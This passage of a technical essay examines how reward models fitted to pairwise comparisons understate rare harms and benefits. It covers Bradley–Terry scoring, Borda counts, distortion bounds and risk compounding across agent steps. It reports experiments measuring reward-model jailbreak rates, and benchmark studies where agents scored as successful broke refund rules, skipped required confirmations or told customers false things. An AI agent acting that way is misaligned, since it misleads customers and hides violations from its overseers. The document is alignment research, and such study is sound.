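IPO also compresses differences when judges sometimes disagree. For a pair considered on its own, an answer that wins 99% of the time gets 98% of the full shift, and one that wins 99.99% of the time gets 99.98%. Under Bradley–Terry, the same change doubles the score gap, from 4.6 to 9.2. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that giving so much weight to small changes near certainty may be undesirable. That concern is reasonable for noisy data, but ordinary comparisons could show that judges reject a disaster more consistently than a blunder only through these small changes.

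### What a large gap measures

Even if judges rejected disasters slightly more consistently than minor errors, and a developer had enough data to measure the difference, the gap in scores would reflect the judges' consistency rather than the severity of the disasters. Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model, and they give an example with two corrections. One removes an obvious misspelling from an otherwise identical answer, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Judges would choose the corrected answer almost every time in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model scores the two improvements as equally important.

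Compressing large differences can overcount trivial faults as well as undercount disasters. Suppose a developer has to choose between two medical models. One spells perfectly but gives a fatal dose in 1 answer out of 100. The other always gives the correct dose but misspells one word in every answer. If either fault lowers an answer's fitted score by 5 points, the first model loses an average of 0.05 points per answer and the second loses 5, so the first model scores higher. But if a misspelling actually lowers utility by 0.01 units and a fatal dose lowers it by 1,000, the first model loses an average of 10 units per answer and the second loses 0.01.

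Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes the problem in terms of attention. Leaving aside biases such as a habit of picking the first answer, the chance of choosing the better answer is

$$P = \sigma(a\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a judge would see after careful thought, and $a$ is the attention that this comparison receives. A misspelling with $\Delta = 0.05$ and $a = 100$ gives a gap of 5. So does a wrong dose with $\Delta = 50$ and $a = 0.1$. If the wrong dose is harder to spot and $a$ falls to 0.01, the gap is only 0.5 and judges choose correctly just 62% of the time. Xing proves that the choices alone can't separate attention from value, so more votes of the same kind would not help.

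A reasonable defence of the scores is that people often choose more reliably when the difference is more important, so reliability can be a useful guide to importance as long as they still make some mistakes. The misspelling example also depends on the judge seeing the same text twice. If the two answers are worded differently, the judge may not notice the error at all.

Suppose judges prefer a clean answer to its misspelled copy 99% of the time and a different answer to that copy 52% of the time, and are evenly split between the clean answer and the different one. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts the misspelled copy only 1.5 points below the clean answer, instead of the 4.6 points that a 99% preference implies on its own. The fit also puts the different answer 0.7 points below the clean one, although judges were evenly split between them. In *What Does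 Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) warn that Bradley–Terry may fit badly when developers create the winning answer by editing the losing one.

### How many comparisons a large gap needs

Even if Bradley–Terry describes the judges exactly, large gaps are expensive to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the cost to the slope of the logistic curve. A small error in the estimated win probability becomes an error in the score of roughly

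$$\text{score error} \approx \frac{\text{probability error}}{\sigma'(d)}, \qquad \sigma'(d) = \sigma(d)\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of the logistic curve is 0.25 at a score gap of 0 and about 0.0066 at a gap of 5. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the win probability therefore shifts the estimated gap by about 0.004 when the gap is 0 and by about 0.15 when it is 5. At a gap of 10, the worse answer wins only 0.0045% of the time, so an error of that size is more than 20 times the probability the developer is trying to measure.

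In Xing's analysis, the same slope gives the information in each label when the judge's attention is known and equal to 1. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 1 therefore takes about 4 comparisons when the gap is near 0, 150 when it is 5, 22,000 when it is 10 and 485 million when it is 20.

This slope also appears in guarantees for training. Shi and colleagues proved that a version of DPO that collects new comparisons as it trains can approximate the true objective. But their error term has the slope in its denominator, so the approximation can fail when rewards cover a wide range.

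Before Chen and colleagues introduced their algorithm, SE-POPO, every known guarantee for RLHF with newly collected comparisons required a number of samples that grew exponentially with the range of rewards. With SE-POPO, the number grows with the seventh power of the range. Doubling the range from 10 to 20 multiplies the required samples by about 22,000 under exponential growth and by 128 under seventh-power growth.

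SE-POPO achieves this by training against one opponent for a while, then making the resulting policy the next opponent. The usual method compares new answers with the starting model's, but a much-improved policy beats that model almost every time and learns little from further wins. Each round of SE-POPO needs to improve the reward by only a moderate amount, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to the range.

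Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent separately, using an 8-billion-parameter model and standard DPO. After three rounds, the version trained against its own recent answers beat the starting model 91% of the time, compared with 89% for the version trained against the starting model's answers. The difference in average reward was much larger. The second version's average reward hardly changed between the second and third rounds because it was already winning nearly every comparison.

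The guarantee for SE-POPO is about finding a policy close to the best one. As the opponents improve, bad answers drop out of the comparisons, so the algorithm never has to learn whether an answer recommending a fatal dose scores 10 or 20 points below a good one. The size of that gap doesn't matter if the policy can avoid such answers, but it does if the policy has to weigh a small risk of one against some other benefit.

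### Recovering a large gap in small steps

A defender of Bradley–Terry can reply that nobody has to compare the best and worst answers directly. Suppose nine intermediate answers lie between the correct dose and the fatal one, dividing the 20-point gap into ten steps of 2 points. Judges prefer the better answer in each neighbouring pair about 88% of the time, which is easy to measure. By Xing's formula, about 95 comparisons per step, or 950 in total, would estimate the whole gap to within a standard error of 1. Comparing the best and worst answers directly would take 485 million comparisons to reach the same precision.

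The argument is sound if log-odds add up along the chain. For any three answers, the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first must sum to zero. Wills and colleagues prove that preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly when this condition holds for every three answers. The condition can fail even when judges rank all the answers in a consistent order, and a larger reward model does not help when it does.

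Human attention can break this condition. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of numbers, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is much easier to see. Most judges choose the better answer in every pair, but if the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. The log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to 2.4, while the direct comparison of A with C gives 0.4.

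Xing measured how far real judgements depart from the condition, using 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. Inconsistencies around cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The departure is small and could have come from mixing different voters and prompts. But the most one-sided pair of models had log-odds of only about 1.8, a win rate of 86%, so these votes can't show whether log-odds still add up over a gap of 20.

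A chain also needs comparisons at every step. Intermediate answers about doses are easy to imagine, since an overdose can be slight, serious or fatal. It is harder to find ten even steps between a program that works and one that erases a customer's records. Without such links, the data provide little information about how the dangerous answers compare with ordinary ones.

Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset's comparisons link the answers that developers will later score, which they call connectivity. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on general-purpose questions. Two datasets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, produced larger score gaps than SHP, which contains preferences from online discussions. But their connectivity to the test questions was much lower, and the models trained on them ranked 74% and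 75% of the test pairs correctly, against 78% for SHP. The experiment measured only whether the models put the answers in the right order, which is easier than getting the size of the gaps right.

Even when a chain of comparisons is complete and its log-odds add up, the score gap between its ends is only the sum of how reliably judges preferred the better answer at each step. Suppose an answer has ten misspellings, and each time one is corrected, judges prefer the new version 88% of the time. The fully corrected answer then scores 20 points above the original, the same gap as between the correct dose and the fatal one.

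## When the harm or benefit falls on a few people or circumstances

A fatal dose is bad for every patient, so any judge who recognises it will reject it, but other answers help or harm only some readers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so RLHF teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. Most users then get slightly better answers, but poorer students may never find out how they could pay for college.

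Suppose that reading about the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 50 for the other 20%. The average effect is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = +9.2 per user. But users judge the answers by how they are affected themselves, so the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model scores it 1.39 points below the answer that leaves the grant out. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the grant appears in 20% of answers after RLHF with β = 1, and in about one in a million with β = 0.1.

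The win rate and the scores would be the same if the grant were worth only 2 to each poorer student. The average effect would then be −0.4, and the assistant would be right to leave the grant out.

Some developers discard even more information before they fit the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that many prominent projects collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice. With three randomly chosen users per pair, the grant answer would win about 10% of comparisons instead of 20%. With large panels, it would almost never win.

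### Unseen judges and unseen events

Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model doesn't see. Let $u(a,z)$ be the utility of answer $a$ in context $z$. Even unlimited comparisons then reveal only

$$P(a \succ b) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathbf{1}\{u(a,z) > u(b,z)\}\big]$$

which is the share of contexts in which $a$ is better than $b$, with ties counting as half. In the college example, $z$ is the user's income. It could also be the instruction that a judge is following, such as to prefer the more helpful answer or the more harmless one, or a momentary lapse of attention.

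In the formula, $z$ can also describe circumstances. Suppose an assistant advises people to drain their water pipes before a winter trip. In four homes out of five, the effort is wasted, at a loss of 1 unit. In the fifth, a hard frost comes and the advice prevents a loss of 50. If people judge the advice in spring, knowing only what happened in their own home, it wins 20% of comparisons, the same share as the answer about the grant. The agent that skips a backup is another example, where $z$ is whether the update fails.

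People and events differ in what the judge already knows. A judge who assesses the advice in autumn doesn't know what the winter will bring, and can weigh a small disadvantage against a large risk. Christiano's defence of comparisons relies on this sort of judgement. But richer students already know that they don't need the grant, so self-interest gives them no reason to count its value to others.

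Adding up gains and losses across people therefore needs its own argument. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences meet the consistency conditions of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

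### Fitted scores follow the Borda count

When contexts disagree, a reward model still has to give each answer a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting score named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. For a set of $n$ answers, it is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

where the comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give each answer any score it likes.

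Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the argument. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score slightly leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

The left-hand side is how often $a$ wins, and the right-hand side is how often the scores predict it will win. The right-hand side grows with $r(a)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found this equation in the 1920s while studying tournament results, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

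The scores can go wrong even when most judges prefer the option with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, which are given names here.

| Answer | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Steady | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Plain | 2 in every context | 2.0 | 0.33 |

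The bold answer beats each of the others 60% of the time and has more than twice the average utility of the steady one. But the steady answer beats the plain one 90% of the time, and those wins give it the highest score. Halpern and colleagues describe a long-standing criticism of the Borda count, that it can favour bland options most people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

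### When the scores match average utility

The fitted scores sometimes do rank answers by average utility. An answer's utility in a given context is its average utility plus a deviation that depends on the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the ranking is correct if these deviations are independent across answers and all follow the same distribution, with a mild condition on its shape. Ordinary misjudgements may roughly meet these conditions. If each judge overestimates or underestimates every answer by a random amount from the same bell curve, the errors don't favour any answer.

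Rare extremes usually violate the condition because they affect some answers much more than others. In the college example, if the answer that leaves out the grant is the baseline, its utility is the same for everyone. The utility of mentioning the grant is then 10.2 below its average for 80% of users and 40.8 above it for the other 20%. A small risk of disaster would satisfy the condition only if every answer carried the same independent risk, and then the risk would be no reason to choose one answer over another.

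A better way of fitting the scores can't solve the problem in general. Suppose one answer always has utility 0. In one case, a second answer has utility 3 for half the judges and −1 for the other half, averaging 1. In another case, it has utility 1 for half the judges and −3 for the other half, averaging −1. Each answer wins half the comparisons in both cases, so any method that uses only comparisons must rank the answers the same way in both, and it will be wrong in at least one.

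The problem remains when each user's choices are partly random. If every user in the college example follows a Bradley–Terry model, the grant answer wins 41.5% of comparisons when poorer students gain 50 and 41.4% when they gain 5. The average effect falls from 9.2 to 0.2, but the win rate hardly changes because poorer students already choose the grant answer more than 99% of the time when they gain 5.

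Pairwise feedback is more likely to capture harms that everybody recognises. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda theorem to show that if people in every hidden context agree about a pair, the fitted reward ranks that pair correctly. This result assumes that each option can receive its own score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse even a unanimous preference, because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

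### Percentiles replace utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues also rewrite the Borda count in a form that explains why extremes get so little weight:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big], \qquad \bar u(a) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[u(a,z)\big]$$

Here $\bar u(a)$ is the average utility of $a$, and $F_z$ turns a utility into a percentile among all the answers in context $z$. The Borda count is therefore an average of percentiles. The worst answer available in a context gets the lowest possible percentile there, whether its utility is −10 or −1,000.

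If utilities in a given context follow a bell curve, an answer one standard deviation above the mean is at the 84th percentile, 34 percentile points higher than an average answer. An answer three standard deviations above the mean is at the 99.87th percentile, so making it ten times as good can add at most 0.13 points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated the effect on rare or uncertain benefits, using options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Each option's average utility therefore equals its number, so option 1 is the best. But the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which places option 1 level with option 0.45.

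Percentiles can still carry some information about intensity. Suppose judges compare eleven answers about college. Poorer students, who are 20% of users, rank the grant answer first and a rival answer last. Richer students, the other 80%, rank the rival one place above the grant answer. On average, the grant answer is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 places ahead, so it gets the higher score even though it loses four out of five direct comparisons with the rival.

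This depends on which other answers the developer included. If the other nine were rewordings of the rival, the grant answer would score lower. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and that adding near-copies can change Bradley–Terry scores. Even in a varied set of eleven, one answer can rank at most ten places above another, no matter how much is at stake for the poorer students.

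### Learning a range of scores

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. If judges preferred $a$ to $b$, its loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the fraction gives the probability that a random draw from $a$'s scores exceeds one from $b$'s. A categorical version spreads the probability over ten fixed scores between 0 and 1. A wide spread suggests that hidden context affects how people judge that answer.

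The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. At first, the reward models could predict from the prompt which instruction the judges had followed. To remove this cue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

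| Reward model | Labels used | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

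The 0.01 quantile is the score that an answer falls below only 1% of the time. Ranking answers by this score cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for the standard model, and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 percentage points. Without this step, both DPL versions gave harmful answers the higher score more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from treating disagreement as a sign of possible harm, which works well when harmful answers are the ones on which judges' instructions conflict. The experiment tested only reward models, not a chatbot trained on the new scores.

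A low quantile does not recover the missing magnitudes, however, and may even favour the worse response. Suppose a developer knew everyone's utilities in the college example. If leaving the grant out counts as 0 for everyone, mentioning it gives −1 to most users and 50 to the rest. Its 0.01 quantile is −1, so a developer who chooses by that quantile leaves the grant out. If mentioning the grant counts as 0 instead, leaving it out gives 1 to most users and −50 to the rest. The 0.01 quantile is now −50, so the same developer mentions the grant. Comparisons can't show which baseline to use, because each user's choice depends only on the difference in utility between the two responses. Average utility favours mentioning the grant under either baseline.

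The 0.01 quantile also leaves out any harm rarer than 1 in 100. CVaR averages over the worst results, so it would include such harm, but a developer would still need to know how bad those results are.

Later research has looked at collecting slightly more data from each person. With only one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole mixture of preferences under certain assumptions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses decision times to give an unbiased estimate of the average strength of preference across anonymous judges. It relies on a psychological model in which people choose faster when the difference between the options is larger. For a very large difference, though, the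 predicted decision time is so short that ordinary variation in reading speed would probably hide it.

### How much average utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 3 means it might achieve only a third of that.

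Their model puts every user's utilities between 0 and 1. Each user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose the better answer. (Gölz and colleagues call this number $\beta$, the letter already used here for the KL penalty.) With unlimited data but only one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

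$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. For large $\eta$, this is about $\eta/2$.

| Method | Distortion if the policy can move freely | Distortion if it must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about η, at most of order η² | can grow exponentially with η, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

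NLHF therefore gives the best possible guarantee. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, users prefer the worst possible answer to the best one 1% of the time, which makes $\eta$ about 4.6 and the guaranteed distortion 2.34. They consider this distortion quite reasonable.

The lower limit comes from a case where a small group has a lot at stake. With $\eta$ at 4.6, suppose one answer gives 2.3% of users a utility of 1 and everyone else 0. Every other answer gives that small group 0 and the remaining 97.7% a utility of 0.01. Every pair of answers then splits its comparisons evenly, so no method can pick out the special answer, although its average utility is 2.34 times that of the others. This happens because the majority's slight preferences fall on the steep part of the logistic curve, where added utility changes the win rate most, while the small group's strong preferences reach the flat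 part, where it changes the win rate little.

RLHF can also make the opposite mistake and give a small group too much influence. Suppose 96% of users value a popular answer at 1, a passable one at 0.22 and a niche one at 0. The other 4% value the niche answer at 1 and the others at 0. With $\eta$ at 4.6, the niche answer beats the popular one in 4.9% of comparisons, and the passable answer beats it in 4.6%. If judges almost always compare the niche and passable answers with the popular one, the niche answer gets a higher score than the passable one. Yet users prefer the passable answer to the niche one in 70% of direct comparisons, and its average utility is about five times higher.

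This ranking does no harm if the policy can give the popular answer. But if the starting model almost never gives that answer and a strict KL limit keeps it rare, RLHF shifts nearly all the probability to the niche answer. NLHF avoids this because it compares a policy directly with the other policies the limit allows.

### What the scale from 0 to 1 hides

The reassuring figure of 2.34 depends on how large the extremes are. Suppose a disaster has utility 0, the best answer has utility 1, and the gap between them is 1,000 times the ordinary difference between two answers. The ordinary difference is then 0.001.

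If users choose the better of two ordinary answers 73% of the time, as they would with a score gap of 1, $\eta$ must be about 1,000. NLHF's distortion bound is then 500, and RLHF's guarantee lies between about 1,000 and 250,000, even with no limit on how far the policy moves. If $\eta$ stays at 4.6, users choose the better ordinary answer only 50.1% of the time, and a developer would need roughly 700,000 comparisons to detect the preference. A single value of $\eta$ can't describe users who notice ordinary differences but can still misjudge disasters.

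A ratio of average utilities is also a poor measure of harm when a disaster has a utility of zero. A policy that causes a disaster in 1% of cases and otherwise gives the best answer, with a utility of 1, has an average utility of 0.99. The ratio of the ideal to this policy is only 1.01, although the policy's average loss per answer is as large as ten ordinary differences in utility. A distortion of 2.34, measured by the same ratio, would allow disasters in 57% of cases.

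For rare benefits, the ratio is more informative. Suppose a breakthrough is worth 1 and an ordinary useful answer is worth 0.001. One policy produces a breakthrough 1% of the time and is otherwise worthless, so its average value is 0.01. Another always gives the ordinary useful answer. The second policy's ratio is 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, which reflects the value lost by choosing it over the first.

These bounds describe the worst case, and a policy may do much better when people agree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that distortion approaches 1 if nearly everyone shares a favourite answer and the policy is free to give it. However, their guarantee weakens quickly at large $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 1,000 and the best single policy falls short of each user's favourite by one ordinary difference on average, the bound allows a loss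 of about half the scale.

### Making the context visible

Brodkey and colleagues' main proposal uses information about an assistant's users instead of measuring intensity. Their method trains one policy that can respond differently to different groups, such as age groups or people with children, even when the groups overlap. In the college example, an assistant with access to users' incomes could mention the grant only to poorer students. The average gain would be 0.2 × 50 = 10, more than the 9.2 from telling everyone, and the developer would need to know only which answer each group prefers.

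Experiments with the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in whichever of six groups fared worst under each method averaged 1.08 for the new method, 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for choosing coffees at random. NLHF raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. In the main test, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which $\eta$ is infinite and the theory provides no guarantee. Because the coffee ratings include no catastrophic outcomes, the results provide little evidence about how the method performs when the stakes are extreme.

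The developer has to name the groups in advance, and small groups require a lot of data. If a group makes up one user in 1,000, the method needs about 1,000 times as many total comparisons to be as accurate for that group as for the whole population. The method also can't help with events that nobody can foresee, such as the failure of tomorrow's database update, because a user's profile won't show them the way it might show that the user is poor.

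### The case against weighting intense preferences

Giving strong preferences more weight, to correct for comparisons undercounting them, carries a risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Suppose 10,000 users each gain 1 from an answer and one user reports a loss of 10,001. Maximising the total would let that one person's report block the answer. With comparisons, the same person changes the win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

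A judge's report may be sincere or tactical. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that estimates each judge's rewards from comparisons and then maximises the average. It shows that a single dishonest judge can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the judge disagrees with all the others and gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. Asking only for comparisons is therefore not enough to prevent manipulation if the method infers the strength of preferences from them.

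Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method under which no judge can ever gain by lying may achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best average utility, where $k$ is the number of judges. As a compromise, they take the median of the judges' estimated preferences for each feature, which greatly reduces the incentive to lie under additional assumptions. One exaggerated report barely moves the median, but a sincere minority with a great deal at stake barely moves it either. In the college example, the median effect of mentioning the grant is −1, so the assistant would leave it out.

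Wojtowicz and colleagues count only which option each person prefers on each question, so exaggerating has no effect. They also consider picking one person at random and following that person's preferences. This would mention the grant 20% of the time, for an average gain of 1.84 instead of 9.2. Removing the incentive to lie therefore means giving up much of what the poorer students stand to gain.

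The Borda count also gives judges an incentive to misreport. A judge who wants one answer to win can rank its strongest rival last, even if the judge thinks that rival is second best. But the number of answers limits how far the judge can move the rival, whereas a reported loss has no natural limit. This is a good reason to cap any one judge's influence, though a cap would also limit honest judges with a lot at stake, such as a student who really needs the money.

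Developers can also limit harm, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average utility while requiring that no person or group loses more than a set amount. Such a rule can protect a minority without letting the strength of feeling its members report decide everything else. To apply the rule, the developer still has to estimate people's losses, so people again have a reason to overstate them.

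The objection is weaker when the hidden context is an event, such as a failed update. A company can often estimate what its lost records were worth, and counting that cost in full gives no group of judges extra power, as long as whoever makes the estimate doesn't benefit from exaggerating it.

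## Events too rare to appear in training, and agents that act in many steps

The examples so far have assumed that the disaster eventually appears in a comparison. If it never does, no label can reflect it, whether the judge ranks the outcomes or gives their exact utilities. For example, a company's estimate of what its lost records were worth can affect training only if an update fails during training.

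If each answer fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain no failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A sample of 100,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of a one-in-a-million failure. Over a billion uses, the same failure happens about 1,000 times. The rankings for InstructGPT covered roughly 130,000 to 300,000 answers, and a sample of that size would miss the failure between 74% and 88% of the time. Even if 100,000 answers contain no failures, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000 at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion uses.

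Suppose the failure has a utility of −1,000,000 and the training reward includes that loss in full. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the failure lowers the average reward by 1, as it should. But nine out of ten training runs with 100,000 samples contain no failures, and in the tenth the failure gets about ten times too much weight.

Reinforcement learning also directly lowers an answer's probability only when the model produces that answer, so as the model improves and produces bad answers less often, it receives fewer corrections. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small model that completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or word fragments). The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact probability that one contained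 a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. A method that deliberately samples bad outputs reduced it much further, although the average rewards were nearly identical. The reward came from a toxicity classifier rather than pairwise comparisons, so the experiment is evidence only about the effect of missing samples.

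### Forecasting failures before they happen

A test can provide useful information about a failure that never occurs in it. A model may refuse two prompts when tested, even though it would give a dangerous answer to one of them once in 1,000 attempts and to the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a particular dangerous answer, without waiting for the model to write it.

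The forecast uses the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. It relies on a pattern in which $-\log p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 elicits a dangerous recipe 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Then $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will elicit a recipe 4.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13% of the time.

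Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk of the worst prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

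The largest simulated deployments had about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, which is still far fewer than the billions of requests that a popular assistant receives. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, whereas real users may change what they ask. The developer has to name the behaviour in advance, and a forecast gives only its frequency, so someone still has to judge how bad each failure would be. The research shows that ordinary testing can miss rare failures, but it doesn't examine whether training on comparisons caused them.

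### Small risks over many steps

An agent can take hundreds or thousands of actions to finish one task. If every step carries an independent risk $q$ of disaster, the risk over $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step becomes about 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 50% over about 6,900.

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this arithmetic to ordinary failures. If a task is a series of equally risky subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them, the agent's success rate halves each time the task's length grows by a fixed amount. Under this model, the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time.

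The risk per step may not be constant, however. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes a later conclusion by Ord that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on, and proves that the usual success curves can't establish this. Suppose half of all tasks are safe and the other half carry a 2 in 10,000 risk of failure per step. The average risk at the first step is 1 in 10,000, but only 43% of attempts fail within 10,000 steps, compared with 63% if every task had the average risk. The failure rate seems to decline because safe tasks make up a growing share of the attempts still running, even though the risk within each task never changes.

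Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models carried out either a short series of steps or one twice as long. In all four, the models were less accurate on the shared steps when the series was longer. A developer who measures the risk of a step in short tests may therefore underestimate its risk in long tasks. The experiments measured ordinary mistakes on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to disasters.

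As with the skipped backup, a comparison of finished runs shows only the risks that came true. If a careless agent finishes slightly sooner than a careful one but takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster at each of 1,000 steps, it will win about 90% of the time. Each win rewards the whole run, including the risks that happened not to lead to disaster.

Long runs make this danger easier to notice, since ten careless runs have a 63% chance of including at least one disaster. But they also make much smaller risks important. At a risk of 1 in 100 million per step, a run of 1,000 steps has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. A training set of 10,000 runs would contain no disasters about 90% of the time, yet ten million uses would produce about 100. A judge who reads the full record of a run could object to a dangerous step that turned out well, but would have to find it among the 1,000 steps.

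### What pass-or-fail rewards leave out

A pass-or-fail reward treats every failure alike. It gives full reward to an agent that skipped a required check but succeeded by luck, and it gives an exceptional solution no more reward than one that barely passes.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often agents broke rules in runs scored as successes. Three models served simulated airline and retail customers in the τ-bench benchmark, and GPT-5 checked the full records against the company's policies. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the reported successes contained a violation, such as breaking a refund rule or telling the customer something false. When these runs were counted as failures, the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts fell to between 2% and 24%.

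*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for a related benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score in 58 runs, but in 48 of them it broke at least one procedural rule, for example by skipping a required confirmation.

Many of these violations were probably minor, and an AI judge can be wrong about them. Neither experiment trained a model on the scores, so the results show that a pass-or-fail signal misses such behaviour, but not that training on that signal produces it.

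### How group scoring hides the size of a reward

A developer can replace the pass-or-fail reward with one that subtracts 1,000,000 for erasing a database. But a popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), discards most of that information. GRPO runs the model several times on the same prompt and gives each run an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

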